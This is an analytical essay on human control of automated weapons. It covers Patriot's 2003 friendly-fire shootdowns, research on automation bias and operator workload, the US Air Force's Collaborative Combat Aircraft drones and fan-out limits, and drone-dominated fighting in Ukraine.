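The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole campaign a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles damaged coalition forces.

It blamed the friendly-fire incidents partly on the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in training exercises, and partly on weak communication between air defence systems. It wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It also criticised crews' largely automatic operating procedure and the training that encouraged them to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

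Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. But there were only nine real missiles, so two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. With so few real targets, the Army would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties to keep mistakes down to 1 percent of engagements. These figures are only illustrative, because many flights never came near a battery. Still, a crew that had watched the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly could have good reason to doubt the next missile symbol on its screen.

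### Operators who became monitors

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. He had warned the Army about the human problems of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. In 2004 Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who was responsible for the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory sent Hawley to investigate.

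Hawley argues that automation had turned operators into monitors. Monitoring needs more expertise, even if it involves less activity, because the operator has to understand the software well enough to recognise when it is wrong. But after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews, gave them less training and tested them on rote drills. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the regulations require. He complains that officials considered a system to be under "positive human control" if there was "a warm body" at the console.

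A warning given eleven years in advance is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, though the main source for this warning is the person who gave it. The warning described the kinds of errors to expect, but Hawley admits that specialists in his field are very weak at predicting how often or when such errors will happen.

### Vigilance, bias and skill

Psychologists have studied each part of this diagnosis separately. The classic experiment on vigilance, reported in Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), grew out of wartime worries about radar operators. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed around 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This helps to answer General Vane's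 question, but it doesn't explain much about 2003. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol and responded within a minute, and the tactical director also responded to the false track, but the information they acted on was wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag, is a better fit. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 percent for students without one. They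 also followed about 65 percent of the recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also followed a wrong recommendation. The students could have found the right answer by looking at a gauge, but the crew had no equivalent. The symbol it saw and the missing IFF reply agreed, and it lacked the communications that might have contradicted them. Calling this bias risks blaming the crew for trusting the only evidence it had.

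Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave similarly, a short course might give an operator confidence in the machine without teaching its weaknesses. This is a guess, since the participants weren't soldiers and no one's life depended on their answers.

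The argument about loss of skill comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms. Operators who take over only when something goes wrong get little practice, yet those situations require the most skill. Patriot provides some direct evidence for this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Automation may not be the main cause, since the Army had chosen what to practise.

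Bainbridge also noticed a problem that better training can't solve. If engineers give a decision to a computer because people are too slow to make it, people will be too slow to check it as well.

### When holding fire also kills

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was stricter than the obvious remedy of having a person approve every shot. Hawley writes that it took Patriot "out of the fight", because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Patriot launched no more missiles in the campaign, and Iraq fired no more that needed stopping. If it had, the restriction, which protected pilots, might have led to the deaths of soldiers on the ground.

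Hawley would keep the automatic mode and thinks it is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Crews can trust a system too little as well as too much, and a crew that examines every track during such an attack will let some missiles through. This is a strong argument for automatic fire against a mass attack, but a weaker defence of what happened in 2003, when the batteries faced nine missiles in a month.

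One compromise is to have different rules for different targets. According to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, the Army lets crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but has different rules for aircraft and cruise missiles, which are slower. This is sensible, but the computer's classification determines which rules apply. Both aircraft lost in 2003 fell under the rapid-response rules because the system had reported a missile.

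The most promising fixes therefore improve the information available before a Patriot crew has to decide, without taking any of the crew's time. The British inquiry concluded that a working IFF transponder would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry's work, added a recommendation that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

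### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board also called for more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army adopted some of this. By 2017, Hawley reports, the Army had accepted that the system can be wrong, added more supervision to the decisions before a launch and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught operators how to query the system's classifications. The Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

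But training was not much longer, and the Army's personnel system still transferred operators before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when testers departed from the script. Shortly before the Army set up its Futures Command in 2018, Defense News reported that the manufacturer was working on the first redesign of Patriot's display in decades. The Army has also decided to connect its missile defences through a common command system, starting with Patriot and the longer-range THAAD. This addresses the isolation of the crew that shot down the Tornado more directly than any change to training would.

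The recent friendly-fire cases are poor tests of these changes. On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* instead suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet, which would make the incident unlike those of 2003. In Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026), Iranian pilots who claim to have caused the confusion also blamed a Kuwaiti jet. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service listed all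 three as losses to friendly fire, which settles whose side fired but doesn't implicate Patriot.

The loss of a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024 is a more relevant case, but its cause is less certain. EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine’s F-16 Fighter Jet* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Patriot may have hit the jet because Ukraine's batteries lacked Link 16, a network that shares a common picture of the sky. Two US military officials had earlier called Patriot friendly fire unlikely, according to the Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* (2024). If the Journal's sources are right, a battery again fired without information that other units could have given it.

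The best official evidence comes from a ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which in December 2024 shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both airmen survived. The Navy's investigation, which U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarised a year later, blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion within it, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, adds that the investigators found failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training, and judged the incident entirely avoidable. Because the Gettysburg doesn't use Patriot, its failure can't show that the Army's reforms failed, but it does suggest that the services have not solved the problems Hawley described.

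### Who controlled the battery, and what it depended on

The three tests of operational centrality all indicate that the machine is central in missile defence. Without the radar and its computer, there would be no interceptions. If the crew stepped away during an attack, a battery in automatic mode could still fire, though people would have to reload and repair it. The machine also contributed most to the result against the nine ballistic missiles. The remaining test is whose limits set the plan. The British inquiry concluded that the planners of the Tornado's route should have taken the Patriot batteries and their likely arcs of fire into account, which means planning the flight around the battery's limits.

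People kept formal control throughout. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules correctly, and the computer's classification had already determined which rule it followed. A working link to headquarters would have made the crew's veto more useful, because headquarters could have given it a reason to use the veto. The most effective human control of Patriot in 2003 came from outside the batteries, when the Air Force ordered them not to fire without permission. That order stopped the friendly fire, but it would also have stopped much of the missile defence.

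## Fighter pilots and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force wants its fighter pilots to lead small groups of uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). These would carry extra missiles and sensors, act as decoys, or go first into airspace too dangerous for a crewed aircraft. Unlike a Patriot crew, whose whole job is to run the battery, a pilot commanding CCAs would also have to fly a jet, possibly under fire.

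The Air Force has ordered two designs, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Prototype names start with a Y, as in YFQ-44A. The F-22 Raptor, a single-seat stealth fighter, will be the first crewed aircraft to work with these CCAs. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, the Air Force wants the first CCAs mainly to carry air-to-air missiles, which suits the F-22 because its main role is fighting other aircraft.

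### General orders

An Apache gunner at level 4 of interoperability draws the drone's route and picks the map square for its camera to view. A pilot alone in a fighter has no time for this, so a CCA needs *mission autonomy*, onboard software that turns a general order into manoeuvres and tasks. If the pilot orders two drones to watch a stretch of coast for enemy fighters, the software has to plan a search pattern, divide the area between the drones, point their radars, keep them clear of friendly aircraft and send them home before they run out of fuel. The pilot may receive no further reports until one of the drones finds something.

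| | Apache crew with a drone at level 4 | Fighter pilot with a CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Crew draws waypoints | Software works it out from the order |
| Sensors | Gunner points the camera and laser | Software points them to suit the order |
| Decision to fire | Crew | Pilot or another human operator |
| Steps of the launch | Crew | Software, within limits the pilot sets |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, such a drone might manoeuvre at level 7 and fire at level 5 within the same minute, so the pilot would have to approve the shot but not most of the flying.

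A general order also leaves the software to make small decisions that the order doesn't mention. If a pilot tells a drone to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker aircraft, the software decides how close the fighters may come and how much danger the drone should accept to stop them. A pilot setting the drone's waypoints would have to make both decisions.

### Who authorises the shot

The U.S. Air Force promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its press release about a July 2026 test, says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In the same press release, Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical weapons programmes, says that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

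These statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a target and the software does the rest, such as moving into position and releasing the missile at the best moment. The drone would then be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. But if the parameters covered any aircraft that crossed a given line in the next ten minutes, nobody would have selected the target, and a drone that fired on that instruction would count as autonomous even though a human had given it permission to shoot. The Air Force has not said publicly how broad the parameters can be.

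Someone other than the pilot may authorise the shot. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes a plan in which either the pilot or another authorised operator assigns an attack to whichever aircraft is best placed, crewed or not. That operator could be on the ground. In August 2026 the U.S. Air Force brought five companies to Springfield, Ohio, to test portable command posts for controlling CCAs.

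### What machine pilots had already shown

Software had beaten a human fighter pilot in simulated dogfights six years earlier, at the AlphaDogfight trials held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs in a tournament, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5-0. The program had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which it flew an enormous number of simulated fights and became more likely to make the choices that led to wins.

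The conditions favored the software. It always had the other aircraft's exact position, whereas real sensors give late and incomplete information. The fights used only guns, and the human wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel his aircraft turn. Heron's program also often attacked head-on, which carries no physical risk in a simulator but which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

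DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024 they announced that machine-learning software had flown it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California in September 2023. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over, but DARPA reported that they had not needed to during the dogfights. DARPA did not reveal who won. Moving from simulator to aircraft took more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

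The X-62A flights are the better evidence that software can fly a fighter hard without hitting anything. But neither project tested whether software can tell friend from foe, because a dogfight exercise has one known opponent. CCAs are supposed to help with long-range fights, where both sides shoot at radar tracks. Patriot failed in 2003 because it misidentified aircraft, and even a program that can outfly any human could make the same mistake.

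Some of this work led directly to the CCAs. Shield AI, which took part in the X-62A project, bought Heron Systems in 2021, and its Hivemind software has since flown CCAs. In 2025 Saab and the German company Helsing tested software in longer-range combat, having it fly a Gripen E fighter through practice missile engagements with a pilot on board.

### From a stand-in to a production order

The first drone that an F-22 pilot directed was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet rather than a CCA. The pilot manoeuvred it using a tablet in the cockpit on 21 October 2025. Lockheed Martin organised the flight, and an Air Force spokesperson described it in Military Times' *F-22 Raptor pairs with Avenger drone in combat flight test* (2025) as an industry proof of concept. In May 2026 General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled an MQ-20 over a satellite link, according to MOAA's *Air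 Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*.

On 16 June 2026 the Air Force chose both CCA designs for production. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reported the first contracts two days later. No fighter pilot had yet directed either design in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) points out that when the two prototypes flew alongside crewed fighters that summer, the fighters did not control them. The Air Force was therefore buying the aircraft before it had tested the teamwork that justified them. The risk is reduced because engineers can update the software after they build the airframe, and the flights with the MQ-20 had given them some practice. It would be more serious if pilots could not manage the drones, since a software update might not fix that.

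The weapons tests were also early steps. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target digital, so the test showed that the drone could launch a missile safely on command, but not that it could shoot anything down. The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, from an internal weapons bay. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, Rogoway (2026) considers the bay a possible advantage over the YFQ-44A, which has to carry its weapons under its wings, where radar can detect them more easily.

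### The October flight

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight for the first time. The pilot, whom the Air Force called an airborne "quarterback", gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A. According to ExecutiveGov, the drone's software interpreted the orders and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time.

*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks the test involved, or whose autonomy software was on board. Shield AI later claimed that the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. It is still not public how many orders the pilot gave, or how much attention they took. Without knowing the orders, it's hard to tell how much the software decided. "Fly to that point and circle"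 and "protect me from whatever is over there" could both count as high-level orders, but a drone needs far more judgment to follow the second.

Later that month, several CCAs, again using Hivemind, flew in formation and practised long-range tactics against other aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported this as a first. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the flight to 26 October and reports that Shield AI did not specify how many drones took part or which models.

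Air Force units have also begun to practise with the drones away from the test teams. Stassis mentions an exercise in which airmen from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew sorties with the Fury and worked out basic procedures. A more demanding test was due in December at Emerald Flag, a Florida exercise with many crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s left Creech for it at the start of the month. The plan was to try the whole sequence from finding a threat to attacking it. When the drones set off, the Air Force had announced only one flight in which a fighter pilot directed a CCA, the October flight with a single drone.

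The Air Force now wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, which Trevithick (2026) describes in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* as an increase over its earlier plans. It has talked of eventually having 1,000. For 2027 it has asked Congress for nearly $1 billion to buy the drones and $1.37 billion for research and development. General Atomics is already building FQ-42s with its own money while it waits for government funding, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

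### How many drones can one pilot lead?

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, 2003) estimates it from *neglect time* (NT), which is how long a machine works acceptably on its own, and *interaction time* (IT), which is how long a person needs to give it new instructions.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 240 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's attention. After helping the first drone, the pilot has 240 seconds before that drone needs help again. In that time the pilot can help 240/30 = 8 others, so one pilot can handle nine drones in all.

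**Fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 240/30 + 1 = 9**

In practice, drones have to wait when the pilot is dodging a missile, needs a moment to remember what a drone was doing, or doesn't notice that it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time (WT) to each interaction. With 50 seconds of waiting, each interaction takes 80 seconds instead of 30, and the pilot can deal with only three other drones before the first needs help again.

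**Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 240/(30 + 50) + 1 = 4**

The table shows how the answer changes with the waiting time, and what happens if better software doubles the time a drone can work alone. Interaction time is 30 seconds throughout.

| Waiting time per interaction | Drones, if each works alone for 240 seconds | Drones, if each works alone for 480 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 17 |
| 10 seconds | 7 | 13 |
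| 30 seconds | 5 | 9 |
| 50 seconds | 4 | 7 |
| 90 seconds | 3 | 5 |

When interactions are short, a small delay greatly reduces the number of drones a pilot can manage. With 50 seconds of waiting, doubling the time each drone can work alone still doesn't bring that number back to nine.

Air combat is likely to violate the formula's assumptions that the drones are identical and need help at regular, well-spaced times. In an ambush, four drones might all need new orders at once, and the last would wait 90 seconds even if the pilot did nothing else. What counts as "acceptably" is also a choice, and neglect time gets longer if commanders are willing to accept worse performance from an unattended drone.

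The simpler version of the formula also assumes that the pilot has no other work. In the example, a pilot with nine drones would be giving orders every second of the flight. If flying the F-22 left only a third of the pilot's time for drones, the estimate would fall from nine drones to three. Adding waiting time, however, can make the estimate too low. Time the pilot spends working out what one drone is doing is unavailable for the others. But a drone that waits only because the pilot is interacting with another adds nothing to the pilot's work, and the formula has already counted that interaction.

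### Testing the formula

Dan Olsen and Stephen Bart Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, had people direct simulated robots through a maze to find targets. They gave people more robots than they could use and counted how many were working at any one time. They reported that the results supported a version of the equation and that it was useful for comparing control screens. The test was a forgiving one because a robot in a maze, unlike a jet, can stop when nobody is attending to it.

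Cummings and Mitchell studied operators controlling simulated drones on missions against air defences. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation and did not realise a drone needed attention. Even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected, including waiting time lowered the estimate by 36 percent. This is strong evidence that the simple formula, which leaves out waiting time, is too optimistic, but weaker evidence for any particular number, because the times came from one simulation.

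*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) tested an upper limit most directly. In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets. They performed clearly worse with 16. The study also suggested that people start to do badly when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the example, this would reduce nine drones to six, before accounting for any waiting.

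These experiments support the idea that fan-out depends on how long machines can work alone and how quickly a person can help them. But the participants sat at desks and did not have to fly an aircraft. Conditions in the Apache simulator study were closer to those in a fighter cockpit, and its gunners spent about half their time looking at video from one drone. They had a pilot in the other seat to fly the helicopter, whereas an F-22 pilot would have to fly the aircraft while supervising drones.

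Attempts outside the laboratory to have one crew control more aircraft have been discouraging. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) describe the Air Force's effort to have one crew control several Predators as a limited success, and they found that existing control stations supported operators poorly even with a single vehicle. CCAs should need much less steering than Predators did, so they may not disappoint in the same way, but the Air Force also expected savings from the Predator effort.

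### Three to eight, and a general's warning

Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that people have proposed three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, and that it isn't clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. With the times in the example, including the 50 seconds of waiting, three drones would each have to work alone for 160 seconds, and eight for 560 seconds, or more than nine minutes. Because the situation in an air battle can change completely in a minute, this would mean trusting each drone with most of the fight.

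On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that the demands on operators' attention were already overwhelming them. He was speaking generally but expected CCAs to add to the problem. Once everything is connected, he said, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." He wanted the cockpit to work like a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

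Cropsey gave no measurements, and the Air Force has not published any from the October flight. His warning still matters because it came from the office buying the drones, which has a strong incentive to sound confident about them. More evidence may come from the exercises. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, commander of the Air Force Warfare Center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that officials would study how changes to mission autonomy affect the pilots as well as the drones.

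### Why overload pushes decisions into software

Each way of raising fan-out shifts some decisions from the pilot to the software. Longer neglect time requires software that can handle more unexpected events without the pilot's input, and shorter interaction time requires less detailed orders. Giving an order to a formation of four drones takes little longer than giving one to a single drone, which is probably the strongest practical reason to develop CCAs that can fly together. The software then has to assign a task to each drone.

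Cropsey's phone has a similar drawback. As he describes it, the system would collect data from every available sensor, interpret it and tell the person responsible for lethal decisions where to point and what to shoot. The pilot would still authorise each shot, but software would choose the few facts and options the pilot saw, and automation bias would make a bad recommendation easy to accept.

Cook and Smallman warn that automation added to watch other automation becomes one more thing for the operator to monitor. If a pilot has to check whether an automated summary is right, the summary may save no time.

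The Air Force could instead give some of the pilot's work to other people. In a two-seat fighter such as the F-15E, the second crew member could manage the drones. Staff in a ground command post could also fly the drones to the battle and manage them until a pilot needed them, much as the Army's ground operators did with the Gray Eagle. Driverless taxi firms also use remote staff to handle problems their cars can't solve. This option deserves more attention than it gets, because it reduces the pilot's work without leaving more decisions to the software. However, people outside the aircraft need a radio link, which an enemy will try to cut.

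### When the data link fails

If a jammer drowns out the pilot's radio order with noise, the drone still has to do something, because it is moving at several hundred miles an hour and burning fuel. At a minimum, its software needs instructions for getting home. An unarmed drone that is searching an area or acting as a decoy could also safely continue following its last order. The case for letting a CCA fly itself is therefore strong even if one pilot leads only one drone.

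According to FlightGlobal, F-22s also operate under strict limits on radio and radar emissions, because an enemy can detect them. These limits have made it hard for F-22s to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. A pilot who has to send an order every few seconds risks revealing the fighter's position. General orders need fewer transmissions, so they are useful even without jamming.

A lost link is harder to plan for when weapons are involved. A pilot might select an enemy aircraft and approve an attack, and the link might then fail twenty seconds before the drone is in position to fire. The engineers could have programmed the drone to do one of three things.

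1. It holds its fire. This is the safest choice for friendly aircraft, but an enemy with a good jammer could then disarm every CCA in the area.
2. It attacks the target that the pilot selected. Directive 3000.09 allows this. The pilot can no longer call it off, though, and the drone might lose the target and pick up a friendly aircraft nearby.
3. It looks for other targets and attacks them. The directive does not let a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform do this when it loses communications, so the drone would need approval as an autonomous weapon.

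The Air Force promises that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". This cannot be literally true of a drone that nobody can reach. It could be true in van Diggelen and colleagues' sense of prior control, if people decide in advance what the drone will do without a link. Such control is reasonable for a short flight towards a target already in view, but it weakens with every minute that passes.

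The public still knows little about how CCAs behave when they are jammed. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists interference and interrupted communications among the things the Air Force has yet to test, along with weapons authorisation and the limits of the drones' tactical autonomy. A satellite link like the one in the F-35 demonstration would give the pilot a second way to reach a drone, but an enemy could try to jam that too. If jamming turns out to be common, the Air Force will have to choose between drones that often return without firing their missiles, which commanders who are losing aircraft will find hard to accept, and drones that fire on old instructions.

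### What the formation depends on

CCAs have not fought yet, so the three tests can only be applied to the Air Force's plans. On the loss test, the drones are not central today, because F-22s can do their job without them. That will remain true for most of the fleet for some time. At four drones per fighter, 500 CCAs would equip at most 125 fighters, with none in repair. Defense Daily mentions an Air Force goal of 1,509 combat-ready fighters, so most squadrons would still have to plan to fight without drones.

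The result of the output test could change sooner. An F-22 usually carries six AIM-120s in its internal bays. Assuming each CCA carries two, four CCAs would carry eight, and the drones might make most of the long-range kills while the pilot authorised every shot. The fighter would then matter mainly because it carries the pilot. This formation would resemble the hunter patrol of drone and helicopter.

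The plan would still have to fit the pilot's limits, though. Drones don't get tired or lose track of one another in the way that people do, and the Air Force can buy more of them, but it can't increase a pilot's attention. For now, the number of drones, the design of the display and the wording of the orders all depend on what one busy person can manage. Engineers are trying to remove that limit, and the easiest way is to have the pilot make fewer decisions.

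## Ukraine: operations built around drones

Collaborative Combat Aircraft have yet to fight, but much simpler drones already cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. The best known is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that often costs a few hundred dollars. Its pilot watches video from its nose camera and flies it, with its explosive charge, into the target. Larger bomber drones drop heavier munitions and return to reload. Reconnaissance drones watch the ground, and ground robots carry supplies, guns or explosives. Few of these machines could follow a general order like those an F-22 pilot gives, and most need a person at the controls throughout.

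### How drones became the main weapon

In the first months after Russia's invasion in February 2022, drones mostly located targets for other weapons. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites an estimate by the French Institute of International Relations that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that his T-72 now sits under netting near the front and works as a fixed gun, because drones would destroy it in an open field.

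*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) traces the change through interviews with Ukrainian brigades and drone regiments. For its 2023 offensive, Ukraine planned to concentrate tanks, infantry and artillery at one point and break through. But by then each side could see the other's forces assembling, mine their path and destroy their mine-clearing vehicles. After the offensive failed, Ukraine was short of soldiers and politics in Washington interrupted its foreign supplies, so it focused on drones, which it could make itself. During 2024 it began to mass-produce FPV and bomber drones, then added ground robots.

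The result was a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones could systematically hunt Russian forces. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front. In May 2023 it had detected 470 in the south alone.

Drones gained this role partly because Ukraine was short of other weapons. Senior officers in its drone regiments told Watling that they use FPVs very inefficiently, on targets better suited to other weapons, because they have no alternative.

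### Living in the kill zone

"Kill zone" is soldiers' name for the strip along the front where drones watch and strike most movement. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May. A Ukrainian corps commander in the east put it at 20 to 25 kilometres on each side and expected 30 by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026). Most FPV kills, however, were within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, according to Ukrainian military statistics that Watling reviewed in 2025.

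Neither army can hold a continuous trench line there. Ukraine keeps soldiers in small foxholes and cellars. According to MyJoyOnline, they can do little more than stay and mark the ground as Ukrainian. One man spent 122 days at the front. Russian attackers usually come in groups of one to three and try to slip between these positions. Some hold sheets of thermal material away from their bodies to hide their heat, while a command post follows them with a drone and directs them by radio. An officer still gives the order, but sends the infantryman where the drone footage shows a gap.

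Supplying the foxholes is at least as dangerous as holding them. Troops used to drive most of the way to the front, but Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now* reports that they now walk the whole way, and that some positions take three days to reach. Ground robots now carry much of the load, handling 70 percent of one brigade's frontline logistics near Kostiantynivka, according to Euromaidan Press, and about 90 percent of frontline supplies in the Pokrovsk sector, according to CEPA, an American policy institute. CEPA adds that trenches now have to be wider and smoother so that the robots can get through. A Ukrainian commander near Kupiansk told DW that Russian crews hunt the robots too.

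Wounded soldiers often wait a long time to get out of the kill zone. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average, while army medicine traditionally aims for treatment within the first "golden hour". One soldier had worn a tourniquet for more than two months when he arrived. Doctors now advise wounded men by video link and send them medicine by drone, DW reports, and ground robots bring some of them out.

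### Hunting the pilots

A factory can replace an FPV drone within days, but training a new pilot takes much longer. Pilots are also vulnerable, even at a distance from the fighting, because they have to stay still while flying. A reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team can't leave quickly once found. Even pilots who use a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link can reveal their position.

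Russian forces therefore search for drone pilots as well as radars, command posts, artillery and electronic warfare equipment (used to jam or trace radio signals). Killing pilots or driving them back shortens the reach of Ukraine's drones and gives Russian infantry more room to move.

Ukraine also targets drone operators, most importantly those of Rubikon, an elite Russian drone organisation that pioneered attacks on supply routes well behind the front and helped Russia to take Pokrovsk. By August 2025 Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill Rubikon's operators, and ISW credits it with greatly reducing the unit's effectiveness by early 2026. Rubikon was also expanding fast and probably taking weaker recruits, so the campaign may explain only part of the decline.

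Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his forces hit 26 percent more Russian pilot positions in March 2026 than in February. In the same statement, which Censor.NET reported in *In March, Russian Federation's total losses rose by 29%* (2026), he put Russia's drone forces at 101,000 people and said Moscow planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year.

### Counting the casualties

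Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drones killed or seriously wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026. The monthly totals that Censor.NET lists in *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) are fairly steady, ranging from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. In September the ministry counted 32,739 casualties from drones, about 70 percent of the 46,230 total Russian losses that the General Staff reported for that month.

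The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) describes how Ukraine verifies and rewards drone hits. Units record each hit on video in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, and Brave1, a defence innovation body, checks it. Each verified hit earns the unit points, which it can exchange for more drones and other equipment.

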